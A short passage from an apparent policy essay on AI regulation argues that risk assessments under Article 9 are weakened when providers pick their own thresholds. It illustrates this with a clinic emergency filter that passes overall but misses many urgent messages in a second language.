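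The critics are most convincing about assessments that end in a filed document. Requiring an assessment is more likely to be worthwhile if a bad result stops the launch. Article 9 partly addresses this by requiring providers to test against measures and thresholds set in advance, but it lets providers choose them. The provider of the clinic's emergency filter could set a threshold of 85% for urgent messages overall, and the filter would pass because it catches 90%. It would fail if the same threshold applied separately to urgent messages in a second language, of which it catches 60%.
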